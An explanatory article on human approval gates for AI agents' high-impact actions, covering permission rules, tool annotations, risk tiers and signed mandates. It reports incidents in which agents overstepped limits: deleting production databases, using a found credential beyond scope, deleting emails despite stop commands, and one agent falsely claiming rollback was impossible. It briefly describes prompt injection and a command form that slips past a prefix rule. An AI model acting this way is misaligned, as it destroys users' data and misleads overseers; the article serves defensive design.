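# Requiring human approval before AI agents take high-impact actions

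## What does it mean to require approval before an agent acts?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and uses tools to take them. Tools are functions that can search files, send email, change a database or call another company's service. An organisation that runs agents can set an approval requirement, which is a rule that a certain kind of action may not run until an authorised person approves it. An approval gate is the software check that enforces this rule. It holds the agent's request until the person approves it, and blocks the action if they refuse.

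A chatbot returns text, so a wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a report on one accident, explains that an agent can use login keys and contact outside services on a user's behalf. An agent's wrong guess can therefore take effect at once. A side effect is a change that a request makes outside the agent's own conversation. Deleting the files in a folder is a side effect, and sometimes a permanent one, but listing them is not.

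Approval is one of several ways to keep a person involved. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, also describes two others. An agent can act first and then show the results for inspection, or it can run alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, halts it. The second approach usually ends in a request for approval too. Inspection afterwards works for a draft that someone can still throw away, but it works badly for a deletion.

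### From the model's output to the changed system

In a hypothetical case, an operations team asks its agent to retire a staging environment, a separate set of servers and storage where engineers test changes before release, because the team believes nobody uses it any more. The agent proposes to delete a storage bucket (a named container for files) called `reports-staging`, which holds 41,200 objects. It also proposes to remove a role (a named set of permissions) called `deployer` and to apply an infrastructure plan (a list of edits to cloud resources) with one change and three deletions. The agent has read nothing indicating that a production report, part of the live business, still uses data from the bucket.

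The deletion of the bucket begins as text. Developers supply the model with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its inputs, and the model can then output something like this:

```json
{ "name": "delete_bucket", "arguments": { "bucket": "reports-staging" } }
```

This is a tool call, a request to run a named function with stated arguments. All 41,200 objects are still in place. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's guide to function calling describes the same division of labour, in which the model returns a call and the application's code executes it.

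The remaining steps depend on the system, but *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol standard for connecting models to outside systems, describes a typical route. The agent's application, called the client in the standard, passes the call to a server, the program that offers the tool. In the staging case, the server would check the arguments and send a deletion request to the storage service, along with a credential such as an access token. The storage service is the system of record, meaning it holds the objects and carries out the change. Its reply returns through the server and the client to the model's conversation.

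Code can stop the call at each handover. The client can decline to forward it. Under the standard, the server can request further input before completing the call. The system of record can reject the call, or schedule the deletion for later so that somebody has time to cancel it. The choice affects how long the wait can last. According to *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation from Cloudflare, a company that hosts agents, a tool server's question to the user typically takes minutes, while an application can hold a whole task in a durable workflow for months or years. When the model writes code that calls tools, Cloudflare's software can record the method and its arguments and pause before the tool runs.

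Some actions never pass through the client. Certain tools, such as web search, run on the model provider's machines, and according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the results come back in the same response, so the customer's code cannot hold the call for approval. Permission rules for tools also don't cover an ordinary program that calls an outside service directly. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives the example of an unattended grading pipeline that writes to the university's course system. The pipeline makes no tool call, so its developers have to build the approval step themselves.

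### Standing access and approval of an action

Another UT Austin lecture separates what an agent can access from when it must ask for approval, both of which every permission system determines. An administrator grants standing access in advance through credentials, and it lasts until someone withdraws it, whereas a person gives approval for a particular action.

| Proposed action | Standing access | Approval |
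|---|---|---|
| Delete the bucket | This agent may delete staging buckets | This agent may delete `reports-staging` and its 41,200 objects now |
| Remove the role | This agent may remove roles | This agent may remove `deployer` now |
| Apply the plan | This agent may apply infrastructure plans | This agent may apply this plan, with its one change and three deletions, now |

The action needs both approval and a credential that permits it. An approved deletion fails if the agent's credential does not cover the bucket, but having the right credential does not show that anybody agreed to this deletion. Agreement to the goal does not show this either, because the manager who asked for the staging environment to be removed may not know that `reports-staging` exists. Under a strict rule from UT Austin, an approval covers one exact effect on one exact state of the system, because an agent given only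 a goal finds its targets, values and recipients while it is running.

An accident in April 2026 shows what can happen when an agent with wide access can act without approval. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, a coding agent was working on a task in the staging environment of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. When the agent ran into a problem with credentials, it used an API token (a key that lets a program send commands to a service) that it had found on the user's machine, and sent one deletion request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The request deleted the storage volume that held the production database.

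Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although narrower tokens existed, and Railway's programming interface ran the deletion immediately, as it would have for a routine deployment script. People had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's web dashboard, but Railway added this window to the programming interface only after the accident. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover several months of data, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway has since restored all of it.

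A token limited to staging would have prevented that deletion. It would not help in the invented case, where `reports-staging` really is a staging bucket and the agent needs permission to delete such buckets to do its job. Administrators write access rules ahead of time for whole groups of resources, so a rule about staging buckets is unlikely to account for one production report that reads from one of them. With an approval requirement, a person reviews the particular deletion before it happens and can ask who reads the bucket.

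### Allow, ask and deny

When a tool call reaches a gate, the software usually allows it without asking anyone, asks a person to decide, or denies it. Which of these is appropriate depends on the risk of the action. In the staging case, an organisation might allow the agent to list a bucket's contents, require a person's approval before it deletes the bucket, and deny any call that touches the production account.

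Rules can overlap, so the software needs an order of precedence. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and a specific rule gets no priority over a broad one. Suppose a similar system has an ask rule for every bucket deletion and an allow rule for deleting buckets whose names end in "-staging". Deleting `reports-staging` matches both rules, so a person must still approve it. For developers who build their own agents on the same software, Anthropic adds that a custom script that returns "allow" cannot skip the deny and ask rules. The University of Vermont notes in its guidance on Claude Code that the check happens before the tool runs and that users cannot override a deny rule set by an administrator.

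A person approving one action can also allow similar actions in the future with a single keystroke. For example, when Claude Code requests approval to run `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the person can choose "Yes" or a "Yes" that also turns off future prompts for that command. The second option saves an allow rule that covers later sessions in the same code repository. This standing permission is harmless for a test command but much less so for a deletion.

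A platform that runs tools from many suppliers also has to find out which of them are dangerous. The Model Context Protocol lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive. A blog post on these labels (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up old files. The agent selects a `delete_file` tool, and the client lists the files before any are deleted. A tool without labels counts as potentially destructive by default. But a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so the post treats the labels as hints and leaves guarantees to other controls.

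### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a gate

Telling an agent to ask before acting doesn't guarantee that it will, though it seems simpler than having the application enforce approval. The instruction becomes part of the model's input and changes how likely different outputs are. If the model outputs a deletion call anyway, the instruction doesn't stop the application from running it.

Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, had told OpenClaw, an agent connected to her email, to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without confirmation, and she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, according to her post quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* includes her explanation that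 the setup had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction. In compaction, the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to fit the model's limited input.

Accounts differ on the damage. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, told an industry conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while Ahmed, who quotes her, writes of "a few lost emails". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. The diagnosis is Yue's own, and she was unsure whether a leftover instruction to be proactive had contributed. Under either explanation, no code checked the model's output before it was applied to the mailbox.

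Repeating the instruction does not supply that code. In July 2025, SaaStr was building an application with an agent on the coding service Replit and had declared a freeze on changes, restating it several times. According to UT Austin, the agent then ran a destructive command against the live database and erased records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely reported that a rollback was impossible.

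PocketOS had written rules as well. In a message reproduced by Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. The quoted rule did not mention storage volumes. The agent also wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect staging only. A model's explanation of its own earlier output is weak evidence of what caused it. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing."

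Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code. Instructions influence which actions the model attempts, while the surrounding program enforces the permission rules regardless of what the model outputs. Good instructions still reduce the number of bad requests that reach the approval step.

An approval gate can pause only the actions it detects. Anthropic warns that a rule blocking commands that begin with `git push` misses the same operation written as `git -C . push`, and it recommends operating-system restrictions where a limit must hold. The PocketOS request, which Railway published, was a general-purpose web command that carried the token. A gate that covered only a dedicated "delete volume" tool would have let it through.

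### Who knows what, and what a mandate is

Three parties take part in an approval. The first is the platform, the general software that runs agents and operates the approval gate for many kinds of work. It has the agent's identity, the tool's name, the arguments and the rule that matched, but no information about what `reports-staging` is or whether 41,200 is a large number.

The domain owner is the team responsible for one kind of action. Here, that is a storage team for the bucket, an identity team for the role and an infrastructure team for the plan. The storage team knows what a deletion destroys, whether a copy exists and how to find out which systems have recently read a bucket, but it may know nothing about today's request.

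The approver is the person entitled to accept or refuse a request. In the staging case, the approver knows why the environment has to go but has no reason to suspect that a production report depends on it unless the request includes that information. The storage team can discover this dependency, which should stop the deletion, but the approver makes the decision, and the software between them has no built-in handling for buckets or reports. The storage team therefore needs a way to specify in advance which details a deletion request must contain and which limits it must respect, in a form that the platform can process without any storage-specific logic.

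A mandate can serve that purpose. It is a record, normally signed, of what a person has authorised an agent to do. A mandate for the bucket might allow this agent to delete only `reports-staging`, and only if it holds no more than 41,200 objects.

Unlike the noun, the verb "to mandate" here means to make something compulsory. Cloudflare notes that regulations "may mandate human approval for certain actions". The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but does not mandate any particular way for users to interact with tools. A company can mandate approvals without holding any mandates, if its approvers press a button that leaves no record of what they agreed to. It can also issue a signed mandate for a task that no rule required anyone to approve.

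## Which actions should wait for a person?

Sending every action to a reviewer produces "rubber-stamp approvals", which people give without really considering the request, according to Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, write that users who see too many prompts start to click "approve" by reflex, but an agent that asks too rarely can do irreversible damage. An organisation therefore has to choose which actions are worth interrupting a person for.

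### Six properties of an action

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they do if they are wrong. Damage is hard to judge directly, so it helps to break it into factors a team can look up or estimate: the number of people or records affected, any gain in privilege, exposure outside the organisation, cost, and the time until somebody notices an error.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the system as well as the command. The team can restore the 41,200 objects in `reports-staging` only if the storage service keeps old versions of files. The `deployer` role holds no data, so an administrator can recreate it in minutes if somebody kept a list of its permissions.

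The number of records an action affects is easy to obtain but is a weak measure of impact by itself, since 41,200 temporary log files may matter less than one signed contract. The number is more useful as a warning that something may be wrong, such as when an agent asks to delete 41,200 objects from a bucket that the team remembers as nearly empty.

Whether a permission change should wait for approval depends partly on whether it adds or removes access. Removing `deployer` takes access away, whereas adding administrator rights to it would let its holders do things that nobody had allowed before. An organisation should require approval before adding such rights, even if it could withdraw them a minute later, because an agent or an attacker could use them in that minute. It should also require approval before making a private bucket public, because making the bucket private again wouldn't retrieve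 the copies that strangers had downloaded.

Cost includes the money an action commits, such as for a purchase or a fleet of rented servers, and the work of repairing a mistake.

An undo option is useful only if somebody notices the error before the option expires. Suppose the production report runs once a month and the storage service keeps deleted buckets for 48 hours. The deletion is technically reversible, but the team would probably discover the mistake weeks after the objects had been permanently lost.

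### Why the tool's name is not enough

The call `delete_bucket` might remove a test copy that a script rebuilds every night or the only copy of a company's invoices. In Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab points out that people know staging and production are different even where a programming interface treats them alike. A rule that matches only the tool's name either requires approval to delete the test copy or lets the agent delete the invoices without approval.

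Adding the environment to the rule helps, but the rule would still miss the production report that reads from `reports-staging`. The agent's request contains none of the facts that would reveal the problem. Most of them are in the storage service.

Some tools also bundle several actions into one call. The infrastructure plan in the staging case makes one change and three deletions, but the agent submits it through a single "apply" tool. If the platform classifies every call to that tool as a change, it treats a plan that deletes a database like a plan that renames a server. The platform has to classify each plan by its contents instead.

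According to UT Austin's slides, "the boundary follows impact, not implementation difficulty." A one-line command can need more scrutiny than a thousand lines of new code on the agent's own test branch.

### Three published classifications

UT Austin sorts effects into five tiers. An agent may read files and logs automatically. It may also make reversible edits in its own workspace. When it makes reversible shared changes, such as a draft pull request (a proposed code change), it notifies people. For emails, grades and deployments, a person must approve the exact action. Deleting data or replacing a root key (a credential that others depend on) needs either two people or a "break-glass" procedure, an emergency override with stronger identity checks, more logging and a review afterwards.

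GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which documents a beta feature of the company's software development platform, divides agent tools into three categories. Read tools only retrieve or display information, write tools create or modify resources, and delete tools delete or irreversibly remove them. By default, only write and delete tools need the user's approval.

AWS recommends that customers set approval tiers by risk. As a baseline, read-only operations proceed without approval and low-risk writes need one reviewer. Financial transactions, data deletion and external communications need stricter approval, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

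Applying the three schemes to the same actions takes some judgment, but the results look roughly like this:

| Action | UT Austin | GitLab | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| List a bucket's contents | Automatic | Allow | Proceed |
| Edit a file in the agent's own workspace | Automatic | Ask | One reviewer |
| Open a draft pull request | Notify | Ask | One reviewer |
| Email a customer | Exact approval | Ask | Stricter approval |
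| Delete production data | Two people or break-glass | Ask | Stricter approval |

GitLab's scheme is the easiest to automate, because an administrator can usually tell from a tool's description whether it reads, writes or deletes. It also distinguishes least between minor and serious actions, giving the user the same kind of prompt for a trivial edit as for a deletion. A cautious organisation that keeps the defaults will get many prompts of little value. Administrators can correct this by manually setting individual tools to allow, ask or deny.

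UT Austin's tiers are closer to what an organisation cares about, but someone has to assign each action to a tier. It lists a "staging object" under shared reversible effects and "delete data" under irreversible ones. Deleting `reports-staging` could fit either tier, depending on whether anyone can restore the objects. The tiers are a good way to express a decision once the team has looked up the facts about the target.

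AWS gives the most useful advice on identifying actions that need approval. It recommends combining fixed properties, such as the type of operation and the resource, with signals available only when the request arrives, including its frequency, the time of day, where it came from and any recent anomalies. An agent that normally deletes one bucket a week might not need approval to delete another test bucket, but its fortieth deletion in an hour should wait for a person.

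AWS also warns against relying on a language model alone for this classification if it has read the same untrusted material as the agent. Text on a web page that causes the agent to delete something could also cause the classifier to rate the deletion as low-risk. AWS therefore recommends using ordinary rules to determine the final classification, with a model's rating as an optional input that the rules check again.

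Standing permissions need the same care, since a person who clicks "don't ask again" exempts every later matching call from approval. AWS recommends tying each standing permission to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it revocable. For higher-risk operations, it recommends either disallowing standing permissions or requiring people to reconfirm them periodically. It advises against wildcard permissions because they remove human oversight from a whole class of operations.

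### Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol

A platform that connects to hundreds of tools would benefit from a reliable risk label on each one. The Model Context Protocol provides risk labels, called annotations, but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Besides a display title, a server can attach four hints to a tool. In a March 2026 post, the project gives each hint's meaning, its default value and an example of what a client might do with it.

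| Hint | Question | Value if missing | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | False | Skip confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add? | True | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | False | Retry after a failure if true |
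| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with outside entities? | True | Check its output for untrusted content if true |

The project's reviewers doubted the value of these hints from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. Under the compromise in the specification, clients treat the hints as untrusted by default and decide how much weight to give them based on what they know about the server.

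That is still the case. In March the Model Context Protocol project counted five open proposals for new annotations or related features, and its interest group on annotations later counted six. The group can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. The changelog for the 28 July 2026 version lists no change to the hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Tool annotations have limits besides dishonest or careless labelling. A hint describes the tool and stays the same from call to call, so `delete_bucket` has `destructiveHint: true` whether it deletes the nightly test copy or the invoices. The interest group is still discussing whether to add runtime annotations, which could change between calls. Many servers provide no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the pessimistic defaults.

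The danger can also lie in a combination of tools. A tool that searches email may be harmless in one session but dangerous in another where the agent also reads untrusted web pages and can send messages. An attacker could hide an instruction in a web page, and the agent might then find and forward private mail. The developer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". A label on the search tool can't show this risk because it doesn't show which other tools the agent has.

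The hints are still worth reading because some errors are much less harmful than others. If an unknown server falsely marks a tool as destructive, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, but if it falsely marks a deletion tool as read-only, files may be deleted without approval. A platform can therefore let any server's hints add an approval step, but it should let them remove one only if the organisation controls or has vetted the server. Even then, the platform should check the target before skipping approval for any action that changes it.

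### Tools that nobody has classified

New tools will arrive before anyone has assessed them. The safest default is to assume, following the protocol's rules for missing values, that an unclassified tool can do serious harm, and to ask a person before each call. If the agent is running unattended and no approver is available, the platform should block the call. UT Austin states explicitly that an operator's absence is not permission.

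GitLab's documentation shows how easily this default can go wrong. Its default table assigns "ask" to write and delete tools, but under its explanation of how rules combine, a tool with no rule at any level defaults to "Always Allow". These are hard to reconcile, so an administrator should test what happens before relying on either. GitLab is stricter about technical failures. If its governance service has a persistent error while working out the rules, the agent receives no tools.

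Huang and Zhou's procedure handles unclassified tools without a special rule. Their gate first blocks anything on the deny list, then allows anything on the list of low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a person. This works as long as the allow list names specific actions. An entry that allows "all storage tools" would also allow a deletion tool that the supplier adds later.

Asking a person about every unknown tool is tedious, which gives the organisation a reason to classify the tool properly. The domain owner is best placed to do this, and should review the classification whenever the supplier changes what the tool does. General-purpose tools, such as a command line or a web request, are harder to classify because they can do almost anything the agent's credentials permit. The platform needs to classify each command given to these tools, and should treat an unfamiliar command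 as unclassified even if the tool is familiar.

### When a review is worth its cost

The criteria identify actions that could be serious, but they do not show how serious an action must be to justify an interruption. A simple calculation can help. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong and L the loss if it goes ahead. Without approval, the expected loss is p × L. With approval, the approver stops a wrong action with probability q, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − q) × L. The organisation also pays c, which covers the time spent on review, the delay and the cost of refusing some good actions by mistake. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

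**p × q × L > c**

The two cases below use assumed figures, chosen to show how the rule works.

| | Delete a production database | Restart a test server |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong, p | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance that the approver stops it, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss if it goes ahead, L | $200,000 | $50 |
| Expected saving, p × q × L | $500 | $0.50 |
| Cost of asking, c | $10 | $10 |
| Result | Ask | Allow |

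The restart is four times as likely to be a mistake as the database deletion, but it isn't worth asking about because a mistaken restart does little harm. These conclusions hold even if the estimates are poor. With the other figures unchanged, requiring approval for the deletion is worthwhile if more than one such request in 10,000 is wrong, or if the approver catches slightly more than one wrong request in 100. For the restart, more than 40% of requests would have to be wrong before approval was worthwhile.

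Most of the six properties affect L. More records, more exposure and slower discovery increase it, while a tested way to undo the action reduces it. Suppose the database service keeps deleted data for 48 hours, and the loss from a mistaken deletion falls to $1,000. The expected saving is then $2.50, so under the rule, asking is no longer worthwhile. Building the undo option may be cheaper than paying for approvals indefinitely, provided someone notices the mistake in time. AWS's request-time signals mainly change p, since an unusual hour or a burst of deletions makes an error more likely.

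The same reasoning applies to a second approver. If adding one raises q from 0.5 to 0.6 for the production deletion, the expected saving rises by $100. That exceeds the $10 cost of another review, so UT Austin's two-person tier makes sense under these assumptions. It would not make sense for a deletion with a loss of $10,000, where the second approver adds only $5 to the expected saving.

Asking can also cost much more than $10. If a live service is failing and each minute costs $100, a ten-minute wait for approval costs $1,000, twice the expected saving in the production case. An organisation could approve a few specific emergency actions in advance, such as restarting a failed server, and still require approval for deletions.

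The least reliable input is usually p, because serious errors are rare and a team may have no failures from which to estimate their frequency. An attacker who can influence the agent also changes p, and may choose a moment when the past average is least relevant. The value of q is uncertain too, and it can fall as the number of requests grows, so teams need to measure it with real approvers. Each extra prompt can therefore make the existing ones less effective, and c should include this loss of effectiveness even though timesheets don't record it.

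Expected values are also a poor guide when a loss would close the company. A business that could survive a thousand losses of $200 might not survive a single loss of $200,000, but the rule treats the two as equal. An organisation might require approval for such actions regardless of the calculation, or bar agents from taking them. The rule only compares requiring approval with allowing the action, so it cannot be used to decide whether the action should be taken at all.

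### Would approval have stopped the known accidents?

Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, himself recovered the executive and company records that Replit's agent deleted in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The only check on the agent was a written freeze on changes, which the software did not enforce. SaaStr adds that it had not realised that development work and live data shared one database.

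Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can't change code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

An approval gate would probably have prevented this deletion. Lemkin had forbidden all changes, so he would have had reason to refuse any request to alter the database, however harmless it looked. Without that ban, the gate would have been less certain to work. UT Austin reports that the command was `npm run db:push`, and a person who believed the agent was using a development copy might have approved it.

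Alexey Grigorev's accident in February 2026 is stronger evidence that a prompt alone may not be enough. Grigorev, who runs the data course site DataTalks.Club, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his newsletter, alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to set up another website. The agent used Terraform, which creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a record of what it manages, called the state file.

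Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old computer, and the agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with an older one that described the production system. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than deleting the resources one at a time. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue.

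The command removed the course platform's database, network, servers and automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his console and restored the data about 24 hours later.

Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev accepts the blame and writes that he relied too heavily on the agent to run Terraform. His timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which makes Terraform proceed without waiting for confirmation. But he had seen the agent's announcement and had a chance to intervene, so he would probably have approved a prompt that read "Run `terraform destroy`?" A list of what would be deleted, beginning with the name of the production database, would have been much more likely to stop him. He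 now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself, and he has switched on deletion protection in Terraform and AWS.

At PocketOS in April 2026, the deletion also erased the backups that Railway stored in the same volume. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the first account by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes car rental firms with no record of the customers who were arriving to collect vehicles. PocketOS had to restart from a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the missing data from its own copies, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

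PocketOS was using a coding tool made by Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Neither those guardrails nor PocketOS's own written rules stopped the request. Crane wrote that he had created the token only to manage web domains and that Railway offered no way to restrict it by operation or environment. Railway disputes the second point but concedes that its setup process didn't make the choice of token obvious.

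Approval would probably have worked here if it had been required for direct requests to Railway. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and a request to remove a storage volume would have looked odd during a task about credentials. But the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, so its description might have made an approver less suspicious. To check that guess, the approver would have needed Railway's record of which service was using the volume.

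The recoveries at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club both depended on copies that the customers couldn't see and didn't know they could use, so neither organisation could have counted on them when deciding whether a deletion was reversible. A team should treat a deletion as irreversible until it has restored the same kind of data from a copy that the deletion would leave intact.

Amazon's case is harder to assess because the parties dispute what happened. The Standard summarises a Financial Times report that engineers allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes in December 2025 and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption to a system used by customers and a second outage involving AI tools.

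Amazon says the interruption was brief and blames a misconfigured role, which it calls a user error that could have happened with any tool. It says the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that the claim of a second event affecting AWS is "entirely false". Neither account mentions lost customer data. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

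If Kiro did propose to delete a live environment, a second engineer who saw the proposal might well have refused it, though the engineer who had already let the tool make changes might not have. Amazon has since required peer review before an engineer or a tool can access production, but a reviewer who grants that access may still never see the particular deletion that follows.

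## How can one platform check approvals for domains it does not understand?

One platform can check approvals for different domains if the mandate separates the fields that every domain shares from the fields that only one domain can interpret. The platform's developers then don't have to write separate checks for buckets, roles and infrastructure plans, which would require a new release whenever a team added a tool.

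### The envelope and the contents

The shared fields contain the mandate's type, its signer, the agent that may use it, its expiry time and the signature. The platform can check these the same way for a deletion as for a permission change.

A mandate's contents name a particular bucket, role or plan and limit what the agent may do to it. To check the limits, the platform calls an evaluator, a small program that the domain owner writes and registers under the name of one kind of limit. For example, if a mandate contains a limit called `com.example.storage.max_objects`, the platform looks up that name and sends the limit and the proposed action to the storage team's evaluator. The evaluator returns a pass or a fail, so the platform doesn't need its own logic for interpreting storage objects.

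In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar registry for a policy engine designed at their company, SuperAgentX AI. A rule in their system names a capability, such as redacting personal data, and the registry determines which program supplies it. A company can therefore replace the program without rewriting the rule.

### How AP2 structures a mandate

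Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a specification for purchases by AI agents. Its payment rules are based on a general model of authorisation, which AP2's *Agent Authorization* suggests other fields could adopt. A person approves a mandate on a trusted surface, a screen or device outside the agent's control, and the agent keeps the mandate. To act, the agent presents the mandate to a verifier, which checks it before letting the action proceed. In the staging case, the verifier is the platform's approval gate.

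The storage team could use this model to define its own mandate type. A much simplified version might look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "com.example.storage.delete.open.1",
  "cnf": { "jwk": "(the agent's public key)" },
  "exp": 1791385200,
  "bucket": "reports-staging",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "com.example.storage.max_objects", "max": 50000 }
  ]
}
```

The `vct` field names the mandate type, which determines the fields and rules that apply. AP2 recommends a prefix that the type's author controls, such as a reversed web domain, so that two companies don't give the same name to different rules. The name ends in a version number. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires software to match the whole name, including the version, so a gate that supports version 1 cannot apply those rules to a version 2 mandate.

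The `constraints` field is a list of testable limits. Each limit has a `type`, which determines what else it contains. For example, a limit on the number of objects needs a maximum, and a limit on opening hours would need a start and an end time.

The `cnf` field identifies the agent's public key. The agent signs with the matching private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Another program that copies the mandate can't use it without the private key. The `exp` field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970.

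An open mandate authorises future actions within its constraints, while a closed mandate is tied to one exact action. If the approver is available to review a particular deletion, they can sign a closed mandate directly. If they approved an open mandate earlier, the agent writes the closed mandate, signs it with its own key and presents both. The verifier receives a closed mandate in either case.

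### The order of the checks

AP2 gives the verifier three steps:

1. Check the chain of signatures. The open mandate's signature must lead back to a party that the verifier trusts, and the closed mandate's signature must match the agent key in the open one.
2. Check that the closed mandate repeats, unchanged, the values that the open mandate already fixed.
3. Evaluate each constraint in the open mandate against the closed mandate, using the rules for that constraint's type.

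The verifier has to check the signatures first to confirm who set the limit. Otherwise, an attacker could write a mandate with a limit of a billion objects and pass the remaining steps.

In the second step, a literal comparison of every field would always fail, because AP2's open and closed types have different names. Literal comparison makes sense for the contents, such as the bucket, and the storage team should list the fields to compare.

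AP2 requires deterministic code for all of these checks, even in a system that otherwise relies on a language model. An evaluator that uses a model to judge whether a deletion is reasonable would not meet this requirement.

Passing the envelope checks doesn't mean the action should go ahead. *JEP Action Mandate Profile (JEP-AMP)* (Wang, 2026), a draft specification for mandates in any field, separates three conclusions: the record is authentic, the mandate is in force, and the verifier's own rules allow this action. The draft defines the checks for the first two and leaves the third to each organisation. A mandate to delete `reports-staging` could be authentic and in force, and the deletion could still break a production report.

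### One deletion, with and without an evaluator

Suppose the approver has signed the open mandate above. The agent writes and signs a closed mandate of type `com.example.storage.delete.1`, which names `reports-staging` and 41,200 objects.

The platform confirms both signatures and the expiry time, then compares the two bucket names, which are identical. If the agent had written `reports-production`, the platform would have rejected the mandate. The check requires no knowledge of buckets because it only compares two pieces of text. The platform then finds the constraint `com.example.storage.max_objects` and calls the storage team's evaluator, which compares 41,200 with 50,000 and returns a pass, so the gate lets the call through.

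If nobody has registered that evaluator, the platform can't check whether the deletion respects the limit, even though the signatures are still valid and the bucket names still match. AP2's rules require the verifier to treat an unknown constraint as failed, so it returns the error `unresolved_constraint`. The platform may then ask a person to approve a closed mandate directly. That person would decide on this deletion of 41,200 objects, so the platform would no longer need the evaluator.

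Under the strict rule, a platform has to stop when it meets a constraint it does not recognise. Ignoring the constraint would be much more convenient, but it could remove the limit that matters most. For example, the storage team might add a second constraint that forbids deleting a bucket if any system has read it in the past 90 days. A platform that recognised only the limit on objects and ignored the other would allow the deletion of `reports-staging` and break the production report.

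A platform that falls back to a person because it lacks the storage team's evaluator may also lack the team's code for finding out who reads a bucket. The approver could then decide with less information than the evaluator would have used. Organisations should treat frequent fallbacks as a fault to fix, particularly since each one adds another approval prompt.

AP2 defines four errors that apply to every kind of mandate:

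| Error | Meaning | Example in the staging case | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invalid_credential` | The mandate fails verification | Another program's key signed the closed mandate | Stop |
| `invalid_mandate` | The mandate does not approve this action | The bucket holds 60,000 objects | Stop |
| `unresolved_constraint` | The verifier does not know a constraint or cannot check it | Nobody registered the evaluator, or the storage service is offline | Ask a person, or use another process |
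| `mandates_not_supported` | The verifier does not accept mandates for this action | The gate has no mandate type for deletions | Use a process without an agent |

An evaluator therefore needs a third result besides pass and fail, for cases it can't check. If the storage service is offline, for example, returning "fail" would make the platform treat a temporary fault as a breach of the mandate, while returning "pass" would leave the limit unenforced during the outage.

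The evaluator also needs a trustworthy number to compare with the limit. The agent wrote "41,200" in the closed mandate, and that number could be wrong. In a purchase under AP2, the price comes from the merchant, who signs the contents of the checkout. The closed mandate contains a hash of those contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. The storage team's evaluator should likewise get the count from the storage service, which is the system of record.

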